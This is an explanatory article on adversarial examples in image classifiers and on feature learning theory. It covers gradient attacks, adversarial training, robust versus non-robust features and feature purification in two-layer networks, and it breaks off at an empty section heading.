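# Feature learning theory and why deep networks learn features that generalise but break under small perturbations

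## What adversarial perturbations and learned features are

A neural network that sorts pictures into categories is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the function labels a collection of example pictures correctly. A good network also generalises, meaning that it correctly labels pictures outside the collection. Since 2013, researchers have known that a change too faint for a person to notice can make such a network mislabel almost any picture it would otherwise get right. A small change to an input, chosen to make a model answer wrongly, is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example.

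Deep networks do well on new pictures, so they cannot have only memorised their examples. But changes that people cannot see can alter their answers, which should not happen if they relied on what people rely on, such as ears, wheels and outlines. The patterns they use must therefore predict the label on fresh data and also break under tiny changes. A feature is a function of the input, often a direction in input space, that a model can use to predict the label. It is robust if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed perturbation, and non-robust if it predicts the label on unaltered data but a small perturbation can reverse that prediction. Feature learning theory is the mathematical study of how a network's hidden weights come to align with particular features during training, and it aims to explain why ordinary training leads to reliance on the non-robust ones.

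### Measuring a small change

An input is a list of d numbers, x, and a perturbation is another list, δ, that the attacker adds to it. The size of δ must stay within a limit ε, called the perturbation radius. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every coordinate at once, each by at most ε. In many dimensions, the two norms can give very different sizes for the same change. For example, if 10,000 coordinates each move by 0.06, the ℓ∞ size is 0.06 and the ℓ2 size is 0.06 × √10,000 = 6.

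Neither norm models human eyesight well. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) lists several alternatives, including measures of perceptibility, but most work still uses the simple norms.

Two accuracies follow. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, and a network f whose sign is the predicted label. For this case Li (2025), in *Theoretical Understanding of Adversarial Examples*, writes:

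clean accuracy = P[ sign f(x) = y ]

robust accuracy = P[ sign f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

An input counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation, so a single successful perturbation makes it an error, however many others fail. Nobody can try every perturbation, so experiments usually report accuracy under a particular attack. This figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it.

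### The findings of 2013 and 2014

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples". They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping pixel values within the valid range. The search succeeded for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Random noise did far less harm than these perturbations. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none correctly classified.

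Surprisingly, the altered images also caused errors in other networks. Examples built for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a separate network with layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused no errors in it. Some examples also worked on networks trained on different images. The errors are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a single training run, though most examples in the 20.3% test did not transfer.

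Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in the input space, which random sampling would hardly ever hit. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for something much plainer. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each of n coordinates by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each coordinate by ε moves every one in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total rises by

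ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

The radius ε stays the same as n grows, but the effect of an aimed change on the output grows in proportion to n. Random changes mostly cancel, so their effect grows only like √n. With 10,000 coordinates of roughly equal weight, the aimed change is about a hundred times as strong as a random one of the same size. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose nearly linear components because these are easier to train, so the same scaling might apply to them.

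The evidence for this view was fairly good. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. Misclassified inputs filled long unbroken stretches along the direction of attack, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

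The linear account does not explain where the weights come from. The sum εmn is large relative to the model's normal output only when the model relies on many coordinates. A linear classifier that puts all its weight on one dependable coordinate is hardly vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out that networks with a hidden layer can represent functions that resist perturbation, but that standard supervised training does not require them to. Linearity alone therefore does not explain the vulnerability, and an explanation must also cover how training selects the function.

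### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Training relies on a loss, L, a number that is large when the model's answer is bad. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which to adjust them, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss. An attacker can run the same machinery on the input instead, holding the weights fixed and stepping so that the loss goes up. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step:

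x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The sign appears because, to first order, changing each input coordinate affects the loss independently of the others. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best move is therefore to shift every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is exactly the worst perturbation for a two-class linear model, but a deep network's gradient changes along the way, so one large step can miss the worst perturbation.

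Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step pulls the result back inside the permitted region. For an ℓ∞ limit, that means clipping every coordinate to within ε of its original value:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The search could get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal. They conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist.

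The defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Standard training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on unaltered data. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice, each round of training approximates the attacker's inner maximisation by perturbing a batch of inputs with PGD, then works on the trainer's outer minimisation by taking an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch. With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Those 2017 records have since been beaten, but the term "adversarial training" still refers to the min-max objective.

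### A two-layer network, neuron by neuron

Most theorems about feature learning concern a small network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(⟨w₁, x⟩ + b₁) + … + aₘ·ReLU(⟨wₘ, x⟩ + bₘ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Each neuron r has a weight vector wᵣ with as many entries as the input. The inner product ⟨wᵣ, x⟩ measures how far the input x points in the direction of wᵣ. The bias bᵣ shifts the threshold below which the neuron outputs zero. Above the threshold, the output grows linearly with the inner product, and the coefficient aᵣ determines whether it counts towards label +1 or label −1. Each neuron therefore detects one direction in input space, so the directions of the vectors wᵣ largely determine which features the network has learned.

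Gradient descent moves these vectors in a way that one can write out in full. With the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), n training examples and learning rate γ, one step is

wᵣ ← wᵣ + (γ·aᵣ/n) × the sum of gᵢ·yᵢ·xᵢ over the examples i on which neuron r is active,

where gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ·f(xᵢ))). The factor gᵢ is close to 1 for examples the network gets badly wrong and close to 0 for examples it gets right with a wide margin. A neuron with positive aᵣ therefore moves towards the active inputs of class +1 and away from those of class −1, and the hard examples pull most. Everything that training adds to a weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs.

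Suppose now that the inputs consist of known feature vectors μ₁, …, μₖ plus noise. Then the weights at any time t also split into known parts:

wᵣ(t) = wᵣ(0) + λᵣ,₁(t)·μ₁ + … + λᵣ,ₖ(t)·μₖ + noise terms.

Li uses this kind of decomposition, which is the field's basic tool. The theorist follows the coefficients λ instead of millions of weights, and asks which coefficients grow, how fast, and whether a neuron ends up with one feature or a mixture of many.

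### Fixed features and moving features

There is a regime in which the hidden weights hardly change at all. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied networks whose layers grow infinitely wide. In that limit, with the scaling they used, each individual neuron's activation changes less and less during training, yet so many neurons contribute that their tiny changes add up to a useful change in the output. The network then behaves like its own linear approximation around the random starting weights w₀:

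f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ⟨∇f(w₀, x), w − w₀⟩.

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a list of features fixed by the random initialisation, and training only determines how to combine them. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of these lists for two inputs, K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(w₀, x), ∇f(w₀, x′)⟩. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. Since K stays constant, training can be analysed as a well-understood linear method.

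The scale of a model's output, rather than its width, is the real cause. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model enters this regime, which they called lazy training, if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, because a tiny change in the weights is then enough to fit the data. In a two-dimensional demonstration, they generated labels with three "teacher" neurons and trained a network of 20 neurons to match them. The neurons moved to the teacher's directions when the weights started small but barely moved when the weights started large, although the network fitted the training data almost perfectly in both cases. In a version with 100 dimensions, the error on new data grew with the size of the initial weights.

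*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes a sliding scale between the two behaviours, where the only free choice once training is stable is how much the hidden layers change. The scale becomes a sharp divide only in the infinite-width limit. In that limit, according to *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), a network within a broad family of scalings either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

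Practical networks seem to be far from the lazy regime. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues measured 89.7% test accuracy for a widened VGG-11, a common image network, and 61.7% for its linearised version. Part of this gap comes from poor optimisation, since the linearised network fitted only 61.0% of its training data. They also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, which is still well below the accuracy from ordinary training.

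The distinction between fixed and learned features matters for explaining brittleness. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) observe in *Feature Purification* that when features are fixed, adversarial training can only reweight them, not change them. A kernel analysis can show that a network is vulnerable, but it cannot trace the vulnerability to directions that training added to the hidden weights, because training barely changes those weights in the kernel regime. Even when the weights do move, explaining the vulnerability requires knowing which directions they moved in.

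Theorists use synthetic data because nobody has a list of the features in a set of photographs to check a network's weights against. Every weight and gradient in a real network can be inspected, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". In synthetic data, the theorist chooses the features, their strength and their frequency, and can then prove which ones a neuron learns. The theorem covers only data of that form, and whether photographs resemble it is a separate empirical question.

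### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known synthetic example, which needs no hidden layer. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. This section uses p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03.

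A single weak feature is almost worthless: its sign matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is another matter. It still has mean 0.03y, but its variance is 1/10,000, so its standard deviation is 0.01. The mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z,

P[correct] = Φ(0.03 / 0.01) = Φ(3) ≈ 0.9987,

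or about 99.9%. Now let an attacker shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 2η. The mean of the average becomes 0.03y − 0.06y = −0.03y, the standard deviation is still 0.01, and

P[correct] = Φ(−0.03 / 0.01) = Φ(−3) ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.1%. Each coordinate has moved by only 6% of its own standard deviation. Had the 10,000 shifts had random signs, the average would typically have moved by 0.06/100 = 0.0006, which is next to nothing. The strong feature, meanwhile, takes the values +1 and −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses x₁ alone scores 95% both before and after the attack.

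Using the strong and weak features together does not help much. The most accurate rule adds the log-odds from each feature. The strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, and the weak ones together contribute 2ηd = 600 times their average, which typically comes to about 18, so the weak features nearly always outweigh the strong one. This rule is right about 99.95% of the time on clean data and about 0.6% of the time after the same shift.

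Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean error e has robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p) at radius 2η or more. For p = 0.95 this bound is 19e, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. An attacked input with a correct strong feature is statistically identical to a clean input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to classify such inputs by their weak features, which indicate the wrong class under attack. These inputs make up 5% of clean data and 95% of attacked data, which gives the factor of 19.

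The same set-up offers a simple reason why adversarial perturbations transfer between models. Any accurate classifier for this distribution must rely on the same weak features, so the same shift will fool it. For a standard kind of linear classifier, and slightly stronger weak features (η at least 4/√d), minimising the ordinary loss provably gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training, which minimises the adversarial loss, gives p for both. Linear classifiers trained on real handwritten digits behaved similarly. The standard one gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation.

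However, the example builds the conflict into the data. Because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, near-perfect accuracy is impossible without the weak ones. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and robust, and the bound would no longer rule anything out. If a network trained on such data were still brittle, the explanation would have to involve the training process as well as the data.

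## The view that brittle features are real patterns in the data

Tsipras and colleagues put their ten thousand weak features into the data by hand. A year later, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), by largely the same group, argued that ordinary photographs contain such features too. The argument starts from the fact that standard training rewards only accuracy. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but if a faint texture that nobody can see predicts "cat" equally well, using the texture lowers the training loss just as much as using the ears. An attacker who reverses the texture then changes the network's answer without changing the ears. On this view, a network fooled by an adversarial perturbation is responding to a pattern that really does go with the label, rather than malfunctioning.

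### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and every feature f is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For positive numbers ρ and γ, and a set Δ of allowed perturbations,

f is ρ-useful if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

f is γ-robustly useful if E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, which means an attacker can make its average agreement with the label negative.

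Both kinds appear in the earlier example. The strong feature has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and a shift of 0.06 lowers it only to 0.84. The average of the 10,000 weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of about 0.95, and the same shift lowers it to about −0.95. Without the shift, this brittle average is slightly more useful than the strong feature.

A classifier in this framework predicts the sign of a sum of its features, weighted by w. Under the simplest loss, −E[ y·(b + Σ w·f(x)) ], a feature lowers the loss by its weight times its usefulness, regardless of its robust usefulness γ. Under adversarial training, a feature that the attacker can reverse tends to raise the loss.

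### Rebuilding the images from a robust network's features

If brittleness comes from features in the data, removing those features should make standard training produce a more robust network. Nobody can delete a feature from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and proceeded as follows.

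1. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Its penultimate layer, g, holds the activations that the final linear classifier adds up, so they took g as the list of features the network uses.
2. For each training image x with label y, they picked another training image at random as a starting point.
3. They changed the pixels of the starting image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent, to make its activations match those of x. In symbols, they minimised ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over the new image x_r.
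4. They gave x_r the label y.

In this "robustified" set, the features that the robust network uses still correlate with the label. Anything left over from the starting image has no systematic relation to the label, because that image was chosen at random. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this set in the standard way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built a second set by the same steps, but took g from a standard network instead of the robust one.

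| Training set and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified images, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

At a radius of 0.25, changing only the data raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48%. Stronger attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the robustified network's accuracy by at most 2%. The pattern also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied g, so the images do not simply encode one network's weights. The control images mostly look like their random starting pictures, so their labels look wrong to a person, yet training on them gives almost 88% accuracy on normal test images.

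The robustified network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this partly to ordinary generalisation error and partly to differences between the rebuilt images and real ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment under ℓ∞ attacks and found an even larger gap. Its robustified network kept 42.2% accuracy at a radius of 3/255, against 3.7% for a standard network, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the outputs of identically trained copies, which suggests that the network had learned non-robust features from the robustified images. Crawford and colleagues think that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, so no filter of this kind can separate them cleanly. That seems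 plausible, and it means that images can be robustified only to a degree.

### Training a network on perturbations and wrong labels

The robustified set indicates that removing some features helps, but it does not establish that non-robust features alone are enough for good predictions. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made training sets in which the perturbation was meant to be the only useful link between image and label. For each training image, they chose a target class t, perturbed the image within a small ℓ2 radius until a standard network classified it as t, and relabelled it as t. A picture of a dog with an invisible change might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on the original test set with its correct labels.

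In one set, they chose the target t at random. In the other, t followed a fixed rule, such as taking the next class on the list, so that every dog was assigned the target "cat" and every cat the target "frog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.5 and on Restricted ImageNet with a radius of 3. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

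| Training set | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Restricted ImageNet, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed-rule targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The Restricted ImageNet numbers are a little harder to interpret, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it pools are dogs. If its test images follow that proportion, always answering "dog" would score about 58%, though nothing in the relabelled training sets favours that answer. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) shows how vulnerable ordinary networks are on this dataset, using separately trained ResNet-50s. A standard one had 98.0% clean accuracy and 4.7% robust accuracy at radius 3, and an adversarially trained one had 92.4% and 81.9%.

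In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that at least some of the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images of the target class, because new networks trained on them did well on real test images. If the original network were merely oversensitive to some direction unrelated to real cats and dogs, perturbations along that direction would still fool it, but a new network trained on them would learn a meaningless direction and do badly on the real images.

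The fixed-rule set is the harder test because, in the random set, the attack may also make robust features predict the new labels. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts with zero correlation with the label. The attack always shifts it towards the target label, which raises the correlation to 0.1. This correlation is weak but has the correct sign, so a network could learn to classify real cats and dogs from it. Under the fixed rule, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled "cat". The correlation starts at −1, and the attack can only raise it to −0.9. A network that learned this feature would get every real test image wrong, so robust features cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the fixed rule.

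The fixed rule also deals with an awkward case in the definitions. Adding a useful robust feature to a useless brittle one gives a sum that formally counts as useful and non-robust. But an attack on such a sum flips only the useless part. The new network would then connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail on the test set, which did not happen in the experiment.

When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the fixed-rule perturbations, the new network mostly predicted the shifted labels, as expected if those images had no strong non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule in their CIFAR-10 replication, so the effect is real, if somewhat smaller in the harder test. Critics dispute what the new network learns from the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial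 examples use no predictive feature of the data.

### A mismatch between two kinds of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which they could calculate the vulnerability. The two classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. Take Σ to be diagonal, so that it just lists the variance σᵢ of each coordinate. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the data most probable, and then predicts

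sign( xᵀΣ⁻¹μ ), which gives coordinate i the weight μᵢ/σᵢ.

A coordinate with little spread gets a large weight even if the class means are close together there. In effect, the classifier measures distance along each coordinate in units of the data's spread, while an ℓ2 attacker measures every coordinate on the same scale.

Suppose, in a two-coordinate example, that the first coordinate has class means ±2 and variance 1, and the second has class means ±0.3 and variance 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights are 2/1 = 2 and 0.3/0.01 = 30, and clean accuracy is 99.98%. An attacker with radius 0.5 can move the first coordinate by half a standard deviation or the second by five standard deviations. Putting nearly all of the perturbation into the second coordinate lowers accuracy to about 29%. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would score 97.7% on clean inputs and 93.3%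 under attack.

The first theorem expresses the vulnerability as a formula. If the attacker pays a price C for the size of the perturbation, with C large enough, the attack raises the loss by

the sum over i of [ (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ − 1))² − 1 ].

Coordinates with small variance dominate the sum. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, which is when the geometry of the data matches the ℓ2 norm. However, the loss is a negative log-likelihood, and the class mean μ drops out of the formula. The theorem therefore measures how improbable an attacker can make an input look, which is related but not identical to how often the label flips.

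Robust training on this problem still learns the true mean, but it learns a larger variance for each coordinate:

σᵢ(robust) = σᵢ/2 + 1/λ + √( σᵢ/λ + σᵢ²/4 ),

where λ falls as the attacker's radius grows. The proof covers a slightly relaxed problem in which the radius limits the typical size of a perturbation, not the size of each one. In the two-coordinate example, a radius of 0.5 corresponds to λ ≈ 4. The learned variances are then about 1.46 and 0.31 instead of 1 and 0.01, and the weights become 1.37 and 0.98 instead of 2 and 30. Clean accuracy falls slightly, to 98.6%, and accuracy under attack rises to about 94.5%. Robust training has treated the narrow coordinate as much noisier than it is, and so has stopped relying on it so heavily.

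In the example, the change also turns the classifier's gradient towards the line that joins the two class means, and the angle between them shrinks from 78° to 27°. Ilyas and colleagues proved a worst-case version of this and offered it as a reason the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

### Why perturbations would transfer

In the synthetic example, perturbations transferred because accurate classifiers relied on the same weak features. Ilyas and colleagues proposed the same explanation for real networks and tested it on five architectures. They trained each architecture on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50, and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a standard network of the same architecture. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the easiest to fool. Five architectures is a small sample, but Engstrom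 and colleagues report that new networks could learn little from perturbations designed not to transfer, which fits the same trend.

The explanation also predicts that transfer should weaken as networks come to learn different features. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, perturbations made against one ResNet-18 reproduced 82% to 91% of its errors in four others that differed only in training settings, but transferred much less well to vision transformers, which have a quite different architecture. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a more extreme case, in which two models were both vulnerable on the same data, but to different small perturbations. Transfer also depends on the training objective, since *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that it was poor between networks trained for different kinds of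 task.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that perturbations from adversarially trained networks transfer better than those from standard networks. This is puzzling because adversarially trained networks should have few non-robust features, so their perturbations might be expected to transfer badly. They tested a selection from their collection of 36 architectures on ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation radius of 16/255. Standard networks averaged 32.9% accuracy on perturbations from other standard networks and 26.6% on those from adversarially trained networks. For adversarially trained targets, the difference was much larger, with 48.1% accuracy on perturbations from standard networks and 13.2% on those from adversarially trained ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found stronger transfer among robust classifiers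 than among standard ones.

These results may still be consistent with the idea that shared features cause transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that different networks agree more closely on robust features than on non-robust ones. Robustness also depends on the size of the perturbation, so a feature that survives a change of 4/255 may well reverse at 16/255. If this is right, transfer comes from any features that networks share and an attacker can alter, and it is weaker evidence for non-robust features specifically than Ilyas and colleagues suggested.

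### Biomedical images

Most of this evidence comes from everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on medical images in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They used five datasets from the MedMNIST collection: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). They used 32 × 32 pixel images, an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and no pretrained weights. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, because some classes are much larger than others.

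Networks trained only on the perturbed and relabelled images beat chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. Normally trained networks did better, with 88.6% on PathMNIST and 82.9% on OctMNIST, while adversarially trained ones scored 76.1% and 72.6%. Under a strong combination of attacks, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy across the five datasets, and the accuracy of the others fell to almost zero.

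Mouton and colleagues then tested the networks on blurred, noisy, compressed and otherwise degraded images. This time the adversarially trained networks mostly did better, though not on PneumoniaMNIST. On PathMNIST the normally trained network fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained one to 45.8%, and on OctMNIST the figures were 27.7% and 60.9%. Non-robust features therefore seem to help on images like those in the training set but to be unreliable when image quality changes, as it can when a hospital uses a different scanner.

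Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so a small leak of robust features could account for part of the accuracy on relabelled images. The degraded images were artificial, and training on similar degradations might have narrowed the gap. Adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so the loss of up to 12 points on clean images is only a rough measure of what non-robust features contribute. The main result still held when Mouton and colleagues doubled the radius to 8/255.

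### Why training would prefer the brittle features

The quantities ρ and γ describe a function and a data distribution, and neither involves a network's weights, its initialisation or the steps of gradient descent. Engstrom and colleagues say that a given model will not necessarily learn the useful non-robust features in a dataset, and they suggest that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of them.

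In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier needs the brittle features to reach near-perfect accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust without them, but standard losses lead to another that is accurate and brittle. Only robust training makes the learner ignore the brittle coordinate.

The fixed-rule experiment raises the same problem with real images. Every perturbed dog in that training set has the label "cat", so a network could fit the new labels quite well with robust features, by recognising dogs in the usual way and answering "cat". Yet the CIFAR-10 network learned enough from the perturbations to classify 43.7% of the real test images correctly, and Engstrom and colleagues report that such networks follow the non-robust association more often than the robust one. Usefulness alone cannot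 explain this preference, since either kind of feature could have fitted the training labels. To explain it, researchers have to follow the weights during training and find out which features gradient descent strengthens, and in what combinations.

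## How gradient descent mixes every feature into each neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li followed the weights from random initialisation to the end of training for one kind of synthetic data. They found that each neuron in a normally trained network learns one robust feature almost completely, plus a small amount of nearly every other feature, which they call a dense mixture. This mixture hardly affects the output on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can exploit it by perturbing all the features at once. Adversarial training removes the mixture and keeps the main feature, a process they call feature purification.

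### Inputs built from a few features at a time

The data come from the sparse coding model, in which every input is a sum of a few features drawn from a very large collection:

x = Mz + ξ

M is a d × d matrix whose columns M₁, …, M_d are the features. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The vector z gives the amount of each feature in the input, and ξ is random noise. About k of the d entries of z are nonzero, where k is much smaller than d. The entries are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Nonzero entries have absolute values between 1/√k and 1, and most are close to 1/√k.

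The label depends on all the features that are present:

y = sign( ⟨w*, z⟩ )

The fixed vector w* has entries of roughly equal magnitude, so all features count about equally. The sign of an entry determines whether a positive amount of the corresponding feature favours label +1 or label −1.

Researchers have long used sparse coding to model images and text. An account of the work by Microsoft Research illustrates this with CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt from the first-layer features of AlexNet, an early deep image network. The rebuilt pictures use from 4.05% down to 0.44% of the features and turn greyer as the share falls. They support the first equation as a rough description of small photographs, but not the second, since nobody has shown that the label "cat" or "lorry" is the sign of an evenly weighted sum of such features.

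The following example uses d = 1,000,000 and k = d^0.36, which is about 145, and ignores constants, logarithms and noise. Each input contains 145 features, each with a strength of +0.083 or −0.083 (that is, ±1/√145), so every input has length 1. Each entry of w* is +1 or −1. The score ⟨w*, z⟩ adds 145 terms of ±0.083 with random signs, so its typical size is also about 1.

### An accurate linear rule and an accurate thresholded rule

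The features are at right angles, so ⟨Mw*, x⟩ equals ⟨w*, z⟩ when there is no noise. A linear classifier with weight vector Mw* is therefore always right on clean inputs, but it is very easy to fool. The vector Mw* has length √d = 1,000, so a perturbation of length τ along it changes the score by 1,000τ. Since the typical score is 1, a perturbation of length 0.001, or 1/√d, is enough to flip the label. Goodfellow and colleagues described this effect for linear models.

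A second rule first measures the amount of each feature, ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩, and treats it as zero if it is smaller than about 0.04, half the strength of a feature that is present. It then adds up the remaining amounts, using the same signs as before. On clean inputs it gives the same answers as the linear rule.

The thresholded rule is robust up to a radius of order 1/√k = 0.083, about 83 times the radius that defeats the linear rule. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of length 0.083 evenly over the million features, each changes by only 0.00008. The absent features stay below the threshold, so the attacker affects only the 145 that are present, and the score changes by about 0.012. A better attack puts the whole perturbation into those 145 features. Each then changes by 0.0069, and the score changes by about 1.

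In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier could be both very accurate and robust, because the strong feature was sometimes wrong. On these data, one rule is both, and a network with a hidden layer can represent it using a pair of ReLUs for each feature. If standard training still produces a brittle network, the cause must be how training selects the weights.

### How a neuron comes to specialise

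In simplified form, the network that Allen-Zhu and Li studied is

f(x) = the sum over neurons r of [ ReLU(⟨wᵣ, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨wᵣ, x⟩ − b) ].

A neuron outputs zero while ⟨wᵣ, x⟩ lies between −b and b. Outside that range, its output changes linearly with the inner product. Gradient descent updates only the hidden weights wᵣ. The output weights stay fixed, and the threshold b follows a schedule set in advance.

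Each neuron starts with small random weights, so it overlaps slightly with every feature. Some overlaps are larger than others by chance. Among a million random overlaps, the largest is typically about five times the standard deviation. For every feature, at least a few neurons start with an unusually large overlap whose sign helps the classification.

The threshold makes the neuron specialise in the feature that has this small head start. If a neuron were active on every input, each gradient step would add equal amounts of all the features, each with the sign given by w*. The neuron would therefore move along Mw* and learn the brittle linear rule.

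With a suitable threshold, a neuron is active mostly on inputs that contain its favoured feature Mⱼ. These inputs have little else in common, so the update mostly increases the overlap between the neuron's weights and Mⱼ. The neuron then responds to Mⱼ more reliably, and later updates strengthen the overlap further until Mⱼ dominates the weights.

### Why each step also adds a little of everything

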